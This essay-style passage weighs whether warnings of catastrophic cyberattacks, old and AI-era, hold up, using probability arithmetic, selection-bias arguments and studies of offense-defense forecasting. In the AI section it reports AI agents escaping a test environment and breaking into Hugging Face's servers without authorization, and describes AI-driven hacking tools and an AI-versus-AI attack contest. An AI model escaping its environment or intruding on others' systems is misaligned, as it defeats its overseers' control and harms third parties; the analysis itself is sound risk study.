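| 1% | 87% | 70% |
| 5% | 49% | 17% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.04% |

Suppose that in 2012 someone thought the yearly chance of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" was either 5% or 20%, with equal probability. Fourteen years without such an attack are about 11 times as probable at 5% as at 20%, so that person should now give the 20% figure a probability of about 8%.

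The absence of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" so far is much weaker evidence against a small yearly risk than against a large one. Someone who started at even odds between a 5% yearly chance of such an attack and no chance should still give the 5% figure a probability of about one in three. If the choice were between 1% and zero, the probability of the 1% figure would fall only from 50% to 46%. Yet a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands of people would justify a good deal of spending.

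None of the officials gave a number, so a critic has to infer one from their words. An attack that is "just around the corner" should presumably be more likely than not within five years, which requires a chance of at least 13% a year. At 13% a year, the chance of fourteen years without an attack would be about 14%. At 20% a year, it would be 4%. By 2026, it is therefore fair to call the claim that an attack was close a failed forecast, but those fourteen years are only weak evidence against the claim that one was possible.

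These calculations assume that the risk stayed the same, which it surely didn't. The column for 1991 is especially doubtful, because far less American infrastructure depended on computer networks then. The risk could also have risen without an attack happening. If the chance of an attack was 1% in the first year after Panetta's speech and rose by one percentage point every year, it would have reached 14% by the fourteenth. The chance of no attack in those 14 years would still have been about 33%. The lack of an attack so far therefore can't rule out a fairly high risk next year.

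A critic should also look at near misses, which a count of catastrophes leaves out. In 2017 hackers got into the system that protects a Saudi petrochemical plant from explosions and leaks of toxic gas. The plant shut down and nobody was hurt, but the hackers had been willing to interfere with equipment that keeps workers alive.

### Does artificial intelligence revive the old warning?

In 2026 the warnings became more urgent. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) describes an open letter in which more than 100 signatories warned that hospitals, technology firms and other companies could soon be at risk from AI-enabled attacks. By December, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026) had adapted the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" to AI.

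*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) discusses a report that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a major catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The companies reportedly expected it within 6 to 12 months. Lawson sees the same script that American cybersecurity policy has followed for thirty years, in which disaster is inevitable, the public will panic, and only the disaster, or the fear of it, will make Washington act. He adds that journalists treat serious people's worry as evidence that the threat is real.

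He is right that worry isn't evidence. A poor record is a good reason to ask new forecasters for better arguments, but it can't show they are wrong, especially when they say the technology has changed.

Some of the technology has clearly changed. *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, an article on the Greek news site enikos.gr that draws on the Washington Post, reports that in November 2026 the FBI warned of criminals using an open-source tool that connects commercial AI models to hacking software. After a person chooses the targets, the software works out how to reach them. According to the FBI, hackers used the tool to steal the personal details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, attackers broke into a backup provider and used its connections to try to enter the systems of more than 2,250 customers.

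These attacks were fast and widespread, but they were thefts and break-ins. They are relevant to Panetta's claim mainly because of Slayton's argument about cost. She found that skilled labor was the largest expense for both the attackers and the defenders in Stuxnet. Software that does some of this work could therefore make such an operation cheaper, though it would help less with knowledge that only the engineers at a particular plant have. Defenders can use the same software, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes no prediction about which side AI will favor in the end.

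Many of the new forecasts describe frequent disruption rather than a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, write that both the boosters and the fiercest critics of AI expect cyber disruptions to become "a way of life". This is closer to what the former White House official Richard Clarke called "daily digital Pearl Harbors", although an attack that comes every day is no longer a surprise. If computer failures became common but killed few people, this forecast would be right even though the attack Panetta warned of had not happened.

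Counting disruptions will also be difficult. In November 2026, a Microsoft service failed worldwide, American aviation authorities halted flights, and Chase bank had an outage. According to 72news.ru, which summarizes the column by VandeHei and Allen, some of that month's failures happened because companies and the government were strengthening their systems against future attacks. Counting every outage as an attack would therefore include some caused by defensive work.

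According to enikos.gr, about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped one AI company's test environment and broke into the servers of another, Hugging Face. Researchers had told the agents to find and exploit flaws in software, but had not foreseen or authorized the escape or the break-in.

Panetta was talking about governments and extremists who choose to attack the United States, so this is mostly a new claim rather than late support for his. Fear of retaliation may explain why governments have held back, but it can't restrain an attack that no government ordered, so the lack of such attacks in the past is a poor guide to this risk. However, breaking into a company's servers is very different from wrecking a power station, and Slayton's point about knowledge of the machinery applies to software agents too.

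The new forecasts are easier to judge than the old ones. According to 72news.ru, the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates said in November 2026 that it was investing on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within a year. That forecast has a deadline and a probability, though "destabilizing" still needs a definition. Its Brier score will be 0.11 if no such attack comes and 0.44 if one does. If the chance had been that high every year since 2012, the probability of fourteen years without such an attack would have been about 0.3%, so Bridgewater's figure makes sense only if the danger has recently grown much larger.

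If a destructive attack comes in 2027, Gorelick will technically have been right, because she only said "at some point", but anyone who heard her in 1996 and expected an attack soon will have been wrong by about thirty years.

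## Which predictions are remembered, and what can a selected list prove?

Gorelick's 1996 prediction is on the standard list because the attack she expected hasn't come. If hackers had blacked out half the country in 1998, writers would probably quote it as a warning the government ignored. People compiled the list after they knew how each case had turned out, and they included only predictions with a reputation for being wrong. This limits what the list can prove, even if every criticism in it is fair.

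### Four failures out of four

A reader might conclude from the list that experts are bad at judging whether attack or defense has the advantage. Suppose experts have made many such judgments and are wrong either 10% or 90% of the time. If someone draws four judgments at random, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.1^4, or 0.01%, at the lower error rate and 0.9^4, or about 66%, at the higher one. Four failures drawn at random would therefore be overwhelming evidence that experts are usually wrong.

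But if only failures can get onto the list, all four entries will be failures whichever error rate is correct. The likelihood ratio is 1, so someone who started at even odds between the two error rates should still be at even odds after reading the list.

| How judgments get onto the list | Chance of four failures if experts err 10% of the time | Chance of four failures if experts err 90% of the time | Likelihood ratio |
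|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.01% | 66% | 6,561 |
| A failure is ten times as likely to get on as a success | 8% | 96% | About 12 |
| Only failures get on | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Readers could learn more about the error rate from the list if its compilers reported how many judgments they had checked. To find four failures, they would have to check about 40 judgments on average if the error rate were 10%, but only four or five if it were 90%. Writers who cite famous failures don't usually report this number.

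The list can still influence people who have never thought about error rates. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Fischhoff therefore warned in *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* that dwelling on failures makes them seem more frequent than they were. He added that any fallible system makes errors in both directions. Critics of a welfare system notice the cheaters who get money, but not the people the system wrongly turns away. Similarly, someone who counts false alarms about attacks should also count the attacks that nobody warned of.

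### What a list of failures can still show

A selected list proves that serious errors happen, and it can show how. For example, the British army's quarrel over indirect fire is good evidence that senior officers can ignore their own observers' reports. That evidence comes from documents about one army, so it doesn't depend on how often other armies made the same mistake.

A general claim about why predictions fail also requires looking at successful ones. Suppose officials ignored a dissenter in eight of ten failed predictions and in 72 of 90 successful ones. The rate is 80% in both groups, so an ignored dissenter does not indicate that a prediction is more likely to fail. Fischhoff noted that people tend to look only at cases in which the supposed cause and the effect both occurred, which here are the eight failures with an ignored dissenter.

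The list might also show which kind of error is more common, if its compilers were equally ready to include both kinds. Critics say attack was overrated in three of the four cases. If the two errors were equally common, a neutral list of four would still include at least three cases of overrating attack about 31% of the time, so this is weak evidence that overrating attack is the more common error.

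The compilers may also have been biased. A writer who started from famous surprise attacks, such as Pearl Harbor, the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the Arab attack on Israel in 1973, would find mostly people who had underrated an attack, though some of them misjudged the enemy's intentions rather than the strength of the attack. Predictions that overrate attack tend to be frightening, which perhaps makes them easier to remember.

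### A prophecy and a myth

Writers also choose which parts of each case to keep. In *"The Bomber Will Always Get Through" — 80 Years Later*, the Lexington Institute (2012), an American defense think tank, called Baldwin's sentence a prophecy that was coming true. It granted that radar had made Baldwin only half right about bombers, but thought nuclear missiles had made the prophecy apply again. It then extended the prophecy to roadside bombs in Iraq, cyberattacks and engineered viruses, because each is a cheap attack that forces the defender to spend heavily.

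Michael Peck quotes the same sentence in The National Interest's *The Myth That Bombers Will Always Get Through* and answers, "It didn't." His evidence includes heavy British losses at Wilhelmshaven in 1939 and heavy American losses over Schweinfurt in 1943. He wanted readers to be equally skeptical of stealth aircraft because the United States was preparing to spend more than $60 billion on a new stealth bomber.

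The two writers disagree less about the Second World War than their titles suggest. Peck concedes that American bombers could always get through in 1943 if losing 20% of them in a single raid was acceptable. He takes "get through" to mean that an air force can bear its losses, while the Lexington Institute takes it to mean that attackers can do harm more cheaply than defenders can prevent it. Each reading supports its writer's view of what the Pentagon should buy. Readers of the two articles would therefore draw opposite lessons from Baldwin's sentence, and neither is the case for disarmament that he was making.

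Another retelling, in the Australian Naval Institute's *How US can keep undersea advantage*, which reproduces the opening of a Hudson Institute report, credits the phrase to "airpower enthusiasts" after the First World War rather than to Baldwin. The change turns his warning about bombers into a boast by people who believed in them, and makes the prediction's failure look more deserved.

The same thing has happened to other famous military sayings. At Spotsylvania in May 1864, the Union general John Sedgwick told soldiers who were dodging Confederate bullets that the enemy "couldn't hit an elephant at this distance". A sharpshooter killed him soon afterward. Martin McMahon, a staff officer standing beside him, wrote that Sedgwick repeated the remark to a soldier and laughed at the soldier's reply before the fatal shot. In the popular version, he dies before he can finish the sentence. The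 remark also illustrates selection on failure, since many other officers must have said such things under fire and lived.

The elder Moltke wrote that no plan of operations extends "with any certainty" beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. People often quote him as saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy. This leaves out the words about certainty and turns a remark about how far ahead a general can reliably plan into a claim that every plan fails.

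### Judgments that nobody quotes

In the early 1990s, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, concluded that the world was probably entering a military revolution. The Defense Department's leaders soon accepted this, according to *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Some enthusiasts went much further and expected that new sensors would make the oceans "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide, and that light vehicles moving at up to 200 kilometers an hour would replace heavy tanks.

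Michael O'Hanlon, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, expressed his skepticism in the 1990s in Brookings' *Beware the RMAnia*, so nobody has to rely on his later memory. In a book published in 2000, he argued that most military technologies would improve only modestly by 2020. Light and other electromagnetic radiation can't penetrate more than about 200 meters of seawater, sonar was already a mature technology, and he saw no developments in engines or armor that would make the fast, lightweight vehicles possible.

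In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) found that he had been right about all of this. In 2006, for example, a Chinese submarine surfaced about five miles from an American aircraft carrier that hadn't detected it. Whether submarines can hide is an important question about attack and defense at sea, and O'Hanlon answered it correctly twenty years ahead. But people are unlikely to repeat a prediction that submarines will still be hard to find, or Sholto Douglas's accurate forecast in 1939 that a fair proportion of the bombers would probably reach their targets.

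### Scoring every forecast

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, observed that writers who think long-range forecasting is possible usually list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while writers who think it is impossible list a few that failed badly. Both kinds of list are selected by outcome, so neither shows how often long-range forecasts succeed.

The alternative is to collect forecasts by a rule that ignores how they turned out and then score all of them. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, did this with forecasts from the 1990s. They searched for publications that described military technology in 2020 and kept five that made enough specific claims: a magazine article, a think-tank report, the findings of an Army project, O'Hanlon's book and a novel.

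Kott and Perconti extracted 81 statements, including one that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). A technology counted as available if anyone in the world had tested a finished system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. When the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti usually adopted the prevailing grade, paying special attention to the graders who knew the field best.

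The average score was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 statements were at least half true. Forecasts about information technology, including sensors and cyberwarfare, averaged 0.87, while forecasts about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright's review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 had found a similar difference. Albright argued that computers and communications had already been getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend.

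This is a much better record than the standard list suggests, but the scoring was probably generous. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to grade. Some of the remaining predictions were easy, such as "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield" and "Multispectral sensors will be available". Satellites had carried multispectral sensors since 1972. The graders also had to interpret brief statements from the 1990s when they already knew which technologies had appeared.

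Other choices could have raised or lowered the score. Kott and Perconti deleted qualifiers, so a statement that something was possible if research went well became a statement that it would happen. They therefore scored a cautious forecast as if it had been confident, whether or not it came true. They also excluded Andrew Krepinevich's 1992 assessment of the coming military revolution, which they considered insightful and prescient, because it gave no target date.

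As Kott and Perconti acknowledged, the study's biggest omission is technology that appeared without anyone predicting it. A forecaster who correctly predicted ten new weapons but missed an eleventh would get a perfect score, even if the eleventh decided the next war.

The success rate also depends on the scoring rule. Kott and Perconti compared their result of 76% with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Fye's team required the event to happen within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed only if the event came between 2014 and 2026. If the technology arrived in 2005, Fye's team would count the forecast as a miss, while Kott and Perconti would count it as a hit. The two studies also used different forecasts, so the rule may explain only part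 of the gap.

Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that someone could judge the offense-defense balance. One of the 81 statements was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. That could be true without showing whether such drones help an invading army more than a defending one. Similarly, someone in 1932 could have predicted the bombers of 1940 in detail and still been wrong about what they would do to London.

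The same gap may explain why another verdict on forecasts for 2020 was much harsher. In 2000 the Pentagon published *Joint Vision 2020*, a plan for keeping American forces superior. The American Conservative's *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020* (2020) called it naive and shortsighted, "a joke, one the military played on itself". Both verdicts could be right, because Kott and Perconti scored whether technologies would exist, while the magazine judged how well officers understood war.

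### O'Hanlon grades himself

In 2000, O'Hanlon predicted whether each of 29 technologies would undergo moderate, high or revolutionary change over the next twenty years. He graded these forecasts himself in his 2018 review.

| Forecast in 2000 | Number of technologies | O'Hanlon's judgment in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 moderate, 2 high |
| High | 8 | 7 moderate, 1 revolutionary |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 revolutionary |

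O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus. By his own figures, he put 19 of the 29 technologies in the right category and was wrong about every one he had expected to change at a high rate. If he had predicted "moderate" change for all 29, he would have been right about 24.

That simple guess would still be more accurate if larger mistakes counted for more. O'Hanlon was off by one category ten times, for a total error of ten. The simple guess would have been off by one category twice and by two categories three times, for a total error of eight. But it would have missed computer hardware and software, which O'Hanlon correctly expected to change the most. The A-minus is fair for his main argument, that there would be no general revolution, but too high for his ability to pick out the technologies that would change faster than average.

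Grading his own predictions also left him some discretion. He defined high change as an improvement of perhaps 50 to 100 percent. Infrared detectors became up to 100 times more sensitive by one measure, yet he left them in the moderate category, partly because infrared light still can't pass through water or metal. That is reasonable, but a less sympathetic grader could have counted the detectors as another miss.

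O'Hanlon acknowledged his worst omission. He had expected computers to improve enormously but had not foreseen how vulnerable they would make the armed forces that relied on them, which he thought might be the most consequential development of the period. His table has no row for this, so the count leaves out the miss. He suggested that his method works fairly well for single technologies because major weapons often take about twenty years to develop, so a forecaster can look at what laboratories are already working on. It works less well when several technologies combine, or when the result depends on how armed forces use them.

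These two reviews aren't independent, since O'Hanlon's book supplied 33 of the statements that Kott and Perconti graded, more than any other source. (Some of the 33 also appeared in other sources.)

### Why the true error rate is still unknown

Muehlhauser reviewed this research for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how much to trust its own long-range forecasts. He found several systematic studies, including Kott and Perconti's, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much from any of them.

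Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. A precise forecast can also be hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources had no figures for exactly that year.

Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so their forecasts usually cannot be given a Brier score. The forecasts also usually lack a simple baseline for comparison, and O'Hanlon's 19 out of 29 looks less impressive against one. Forecasters may not have tried very hard to be accurate, because in most of the exercises Muehlhauser examined, nobody seems to have planned to check the answers.

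He thought Philip Tetlock's studies of expert political judgment came closest to avoiding these problems. Tetlock gave experts questions with fixed answer choices, such as whether a country's defense spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget, so he could compare their predictions with random guessing. But the "long-term" results he published in 2005 mostly covered three to five years, much less than the time between Baldwin's speech and the Blitz.

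Nobody knows how often experts misjudge the balance between attack and defense ten or twenty years ahead. The standard list of failures leaves this rate out, and the better studies, which avoid selecting only failures, don't provide it either.

### What seemed important at the time

Some selection happens before anyone compiles a list of failures, because historians can't write about everything. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that even an observer who knew everything about the past and present couldn't say which events historians would consider important, because that depends on what happens later. The storming of the Bastille in 1789, for example, owes much of its importance to the revolution that followed and to later revolutionaries who learned from it.

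*Predicting history* (Risi and Sharma, 2019) tested this idea on almost two million cables that American diplomats and officials sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, or about one in 1,100, for the official record of American foreign policy. The researchers estimated how important each cable had seemed at the time from the labels its author had given it, such as its level of secrecy and whether it needed the secretary of state's attention.

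The cables with the highest scores were only four percentage points more likely to appear in the official record than those with the lowest, but that is a large relative difference because the average cable's chance was only 0.09%. The people who wrote the cables had some sense of what would matter later, but not enough to pick it out from so much routine business.

Risi and Sharma then tried to predict which cables from 1979 the historians had chosen.

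| Method | Cables picked | Picked correctly | Chosen cables missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance as labeled at the time | 770 | 17 | 151 |
| Computer model trained on the 1973–78 choices | 200 | 27 | 141 |

The computer model also used the text of the cables. It did better than the table suggests, because 83 of its 173 wrong picks covered the same subjects as cables the historians had chosen. Still, both methods missed more than 80% of the chosen cables. One chosen cable that the model rated among the least important was an unclassified administrative message about a policy against hiring gay people, which historians now see as part of the history of gay rights.

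The labels are an imperfect measure, since a secret cable can be unimportant and the historians probably didn't read all two million cables. Matthew Connelly, a historian who worked on the study, told Scientific American that he saw "a kind of narcissism of the present" in how often people call something historic.

Cables aren't predictions, so the study is only indirect evidence about how Baldwin's sentence became famous. But the sentence fits the same pattern. Holman found that newspapers seldom quoted it in 1932, yet it is now probably the best-known remark about bombing from that decade.

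## Which lessons for forecasting AI hold up?

Writers now cite military history, including some famous failed predictions, in arguments about artificial intelligence. They mostly draw one of four lessons: experts overrate attack, the offense-defense balance seldom shifts, people should discount alarming forecasts, or defenders catch up. Nobody knows how often past judgments failed, so any lesson that depends on that rate is weak. A lesson is stronger if it rests on a reason why attackers or defenders should gain more from a new tool, because people can check whether that reason applies to AI.

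### Lessons from the record

The Hoover Institution essay that used 1914 and Baldwin to play down drones and cyber warfare illustrates the first lesson. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) are more cautious in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, where they write that most analysts before the First World War failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had helped the defense, and that attempts to forecast such changes "are often unsuccessful". But 1914 is only one case, and a less clear failure than they suggest, since many officers already knew what modern firepower did to men in the open.

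Other writers use the case of 1914 to warn against faith in defense. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt. 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a "cult of the defensive" among people who expect better defensive technology to make AI and biotechnology safe. If 1914 can support warnings against faith in attack and faith in defense equally well, it isn't much evidence for either warning.

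The essay has a better argument, which doesn't depend on what happened in 1914. Suppose country A must spend $3 to overcome each $1 that country B spends on defense, and $6 to stop each $1 that B spends on attack. A is at a disadvantage either way, but defending costs it twice as much as attacking, so it has a reason to strike first. If B improves its defenses until A must spend $4 to overcome each $1, attacking is still cheaper for A than defending. A technology can therefore help one defender without making war less likely.

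Maxwell Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* makes the best case that the balance seldom shifts. Since the 1970s the cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million, yet hackers have neither taken over the internet nor disappeared. Between 1400 and 2013 the rate of deaths in war varied a lot but had almost no long-run trend. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell about a millionfold without a noticeable change in biological attacks. Tabarrok concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different needs strong evidence.

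This is better evidence than four famous failures, because he didn't pick the years for having gone wrong. But deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance. One commenter on Tabarrok's post observed that the First World War was notorious for strong defenses, yet deaths peaked then. Another pointed out that people put valuable things online only if they can mostly protect them, so losses would look modest even if defense were much harder. A third noted that if a shift had ever been large enough to end civilization, nobody would be here to study the records. The death rate also ranged from roughly 1 to 100 per 100,000 people a year, so even a temporary shift could be a disaster.

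Tabarrok's tentative explanation for the stability is easier to check. Invaders have to defend what they conquer, and hackers need good security of their own, so a tool that makes attack or defense easier may not give anyone a lasting advantage. This explanation fits two rival governments fairly well, but it fits much worse when the attacker is a terrorist with nothing to defend.

Lawson complains that the AI warnings of 2026 follow the same pattern as warnings from thirty years ago. This is probably the best argument for discounting alarm, and his evidence is better than the standard list of examples because he studied a whole series of cyber warnings. But we can't tell from those past warnings how many security flaws a new program will find.

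Some worried forecasters also did well. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) discussed a hacking contest whose winning AI system then did poorly against human experts, and predicted that such systems would improve rapidly in the coming years. The systems did, though citing only this success would be another case of selecting by outcome. The report's main warning, that "absent preparation" AI would increase the number, scale and diversity of attacks possible at a given level of capability, is harder to grade. Defenders prepared to some extent, so the condition wasn't fully met. And even if more attacks became possible, attackers might not have carried them out.

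### Why more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

The claim that defenders catch up has the clearest mechanism. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) analyzes what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more.

Their first model is an invasion across a border with ten points where the attacker might break through. Suppose each side can fit only one division at a point, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength there. If each side has two divisions, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it puts a fifth of a division at each point. The attacker sends one division to each of two points, loses 0.4 of a division at each, and gets 1.2 divisions through. If each side has five divisions, the defender can put half a division at each point, which is enough to stop a full division, so nothing gets through.

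The second model is about zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. If a program has N flaws, and the attacker and defender find A and D of them at random, the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N zero-days. The table shows a program with 100 flaws when both sides find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
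|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90 | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 99 | About 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

In the middle column, more effort helps the attacker until each side has found half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. But the last column shows that an attacker who needs only one zero-day is barely hindered until the defender has found almost all the flaws.

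The attacker does have to do more work, however, as the defender finds more flaws. When the defender has found 50, an attacker must find about two on average to get one zero-day. That rises to about nine when the defender has found 90, and about 50 when the defender has found 99. A government might do that much work to reach an important target, but a criminal would probably look for an easier one.

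One zero-day may also not be enough to complete an attack. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that attackers commonly need several steps and risk detection at each one. If an attack takes five steps and defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each, the attacker will finish undetected about a third of the time.

The software model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, which may not hold if both use similar AI tools. If each side finds the same 50 flaws, the attacker gets no zero-days instead of 25. Such overlap is plausible, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI agents built on the same model may fail in the same ways. But an attacker with a better or different tool would still find flaws that the defender had missed.

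The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws while the two sides search. But programs change all the time, and both of these safety reports note that AI coding tools can introduce new vulnerabilities. A defender who fixes 90 flaws a month while programmers add 100 will never finish. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore say defenders would win in the long run only if they could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. They call the short-term effect of automation "ambiguous".

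In some conflicts, defenders might never catch up. If a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 80% of the interceptors hit, two missiles get through when ten are fired, and 20 get through when 100 are fired. More missiles on both sides therefore mean more hits on the ship. A defender could in theory fire enough interceptors to cover every path to the ship, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this would work because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Whether defenders eventually benefit depends on whether they can cover every route an attacker might use.

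None of this depends on the standard list, although Garfinkel and Dafoe use the Maginot Line as an illustration. They think France would plausibly have done better if both sides had spent twice as much, because it could have fortified the Belgian border too. That is doubtful, because their invasion model assumes that both sides distribute their forces optimally. The French overmanned the Line and neglected Sedan, and they might have misplaced any extra troops too.

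The model works best for increases in something that already exists, such as searching for software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the effects of a new form of force are harder to foresee, because people learn how to use it partly by trial and error. An AI system that plans and carries out a whole attack might be such a new form.

### Do defenders keep up?

Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, partly because large security companies have so much data to train defensive systems on, but expects attackers to do well in the meantime, while bureaucratic organizations are slow to adopt AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly thinks defenders could gain more than attackers if AI does its tasks reliably and defenders keep up with new flaws and tactics, but calls that advantage "far from guaranteed".

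Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, doubt that most companies will keep up. They point out that the argument from scaling assumes defenders invest. Google can afford to search its software for flaws and fix them quickly, but many other companies run old software with few security staff. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

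A flaw remains useful to attackers until the computer's owner installs the fix. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the 2017 WannaCry attack, which Murphy and Stone say caused more than $4 billion in losses. Suppose attackers go from finding ten of a computer's 100 flaws to finding 50, while its owner fixes only ten. The attackers can then expect 45 usable flaws instead of nine.

Many poorly defended companies have been safe because they weren't worth attacking. Suppose an attack costs a criminal $10,000 in skilled labor and has a 1% chance of earning $500,000. It earns $5,000 on average, which is less than it costs. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same attack becomes profitable, even if the company's defenses haven't changed. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, which would weaken the threat of arrest.

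Murphy and Stone's argument is plausible, and anyone can check it by measuring what attacks cost and how quickly companies install updates. But they predict a "dramatically increased number of attacks in the near future" without saying how many attacks or how soon. Companies might also invest more once attacks become common, although Murphy and Stone think this will happen only after serious losses.

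Direct tests of AI attackers against AI defenders are still rare. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between two teams of AI agents. Each team had one agent defending a vulnerable computer and another attacking the other team's identical computer. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

| What counts as success | Teams that succeeded, out of 46 |
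|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the other computer | 13 (28.3%) |
| Defense: fixing at least one flaw | 25 (54.3%) |
| Defense: fixing a flaw and keeping all services running | 11 (23.9%) |
| Defense: the same, with no intrusion | 7 (15.2%) |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers on the loosest measure, with no significant difference on the two stricter ones. Balassone and colleagues call this the first controlled evidence against the claim that AI gives attackers the advantage. The evidence is weak because there were so few matches that the test could easily have missed a real difference. When attackers are compared with the defenders who kept everything running, the 95% confidence interval extends from a 14-point lead for defense to a 22-point lead for attack.

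The two sides also had different tasks, so a higher success rate may just mean an easier task. The defenders started with administrator passwords, while the attackers had only a network address. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. The first two authors are also affiliated with the company whose software ran the agents. The contest is still useful because it shows how much the result depends on the definition of a successful defense.

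The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain whether AI will benefit attackers or defenders more. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the answer varies from tool to tool and depends partly on how people decide to develop and use AI. That seems right. A well-funded defender might win eventually, for the reasons Garfinkel and Dafoe give, even though a neglected company could lose first, for the reasons Murphy and Stone give.

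### Turning "AI favors the attacker" into predictions

People often make claims about AI and cyberattacks in a form that nobody could refute. For example, Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that attacks using AI-generated malware "could cripple a nation's financial systems or critical infrastructure", but they give no date or probability. Leaving these out is reasonable in a textbook that introduces a risk, but not in a forecast.

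Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a much more precise prediction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, it said that AI would almost certainly (95–100%) make cyberattacks more effective and efficient by 2027. The prediction compares future attackers with past ones, so even if it comes true, it won't show whether AI has helped attackers more than defenders.

A prediction is useful when the two sides of the debate would give it different probabilities. The next table turns the claim "AI favors the attacker in cyberspace" into four such predictions. The probabilities are invented to show what each side might commit to.

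| What "favors" might mean | Prediction | If AI favors attackers | If AI favors defenders | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary companies fall behind | In the British government's 2028 survey, fewer than 45% of businesses have a policy of installing updates within two weeks | 85% | 65% | A figure of 45% or more |
| Neglected flaws become more costly | By December 31, 2028, a new attack through a flaw that already had a fix causes at least $4 billion in damage | 35% | 10% | No such attack by that date |
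| Well-defended software becomes less safe | Google reports more zero-days used against its Chrome browser in 2028 than in 2026 | 60% | 30% | The same number or fewer |
| AI is better at attacking than defending | If researchers repeat the 2025 contest by the end of 2028 with at least 200 matches, attackers get in significantly more often than defenders fix a flaw and keep services running | 55% | 25% | No significant lead for attackers |

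Each prediction could be refuted without refuting the general belief. If no $4 billion attack comes, someone who started at even odds between the two views should still give the attacker's view about a 42% chance, because even its supporters thought such an attack would probably not happen. If all four predictions turn out false, the chance falls to about 10%, and if all four come true it rises to about 95%. (These two figures assume that each result is independent of the others, which isn't quite true, so the real changes should be smaller.)

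The measures also have faults. A company may have an update policy but ignore it, and Google may report more zero-days because it has become better at noticing them. Damage estimates vary so much that the two sides should agree in advance whose estimate to use. If nobody repeats the contest, the fourth prediction is untested rather than false.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn doubts that it is worth settling whether AI favors attackers or defenders overall, arguing that the goal is to help defenders either way. This is a good reason to fix known flaws without waiting for an answer. But a government deciding how much to spend, or whether to restrict a new AI model, still needs to know how large the danger is and who faces it.

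### What a written forecast settles

A few groups now write down their AI forecasts and check them later. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, graded the 2025 predictions in AI 2027, its April 2025 scenario. It estimated that progress on the things it could measure was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, changes predicted to take a year would take about 18 months.

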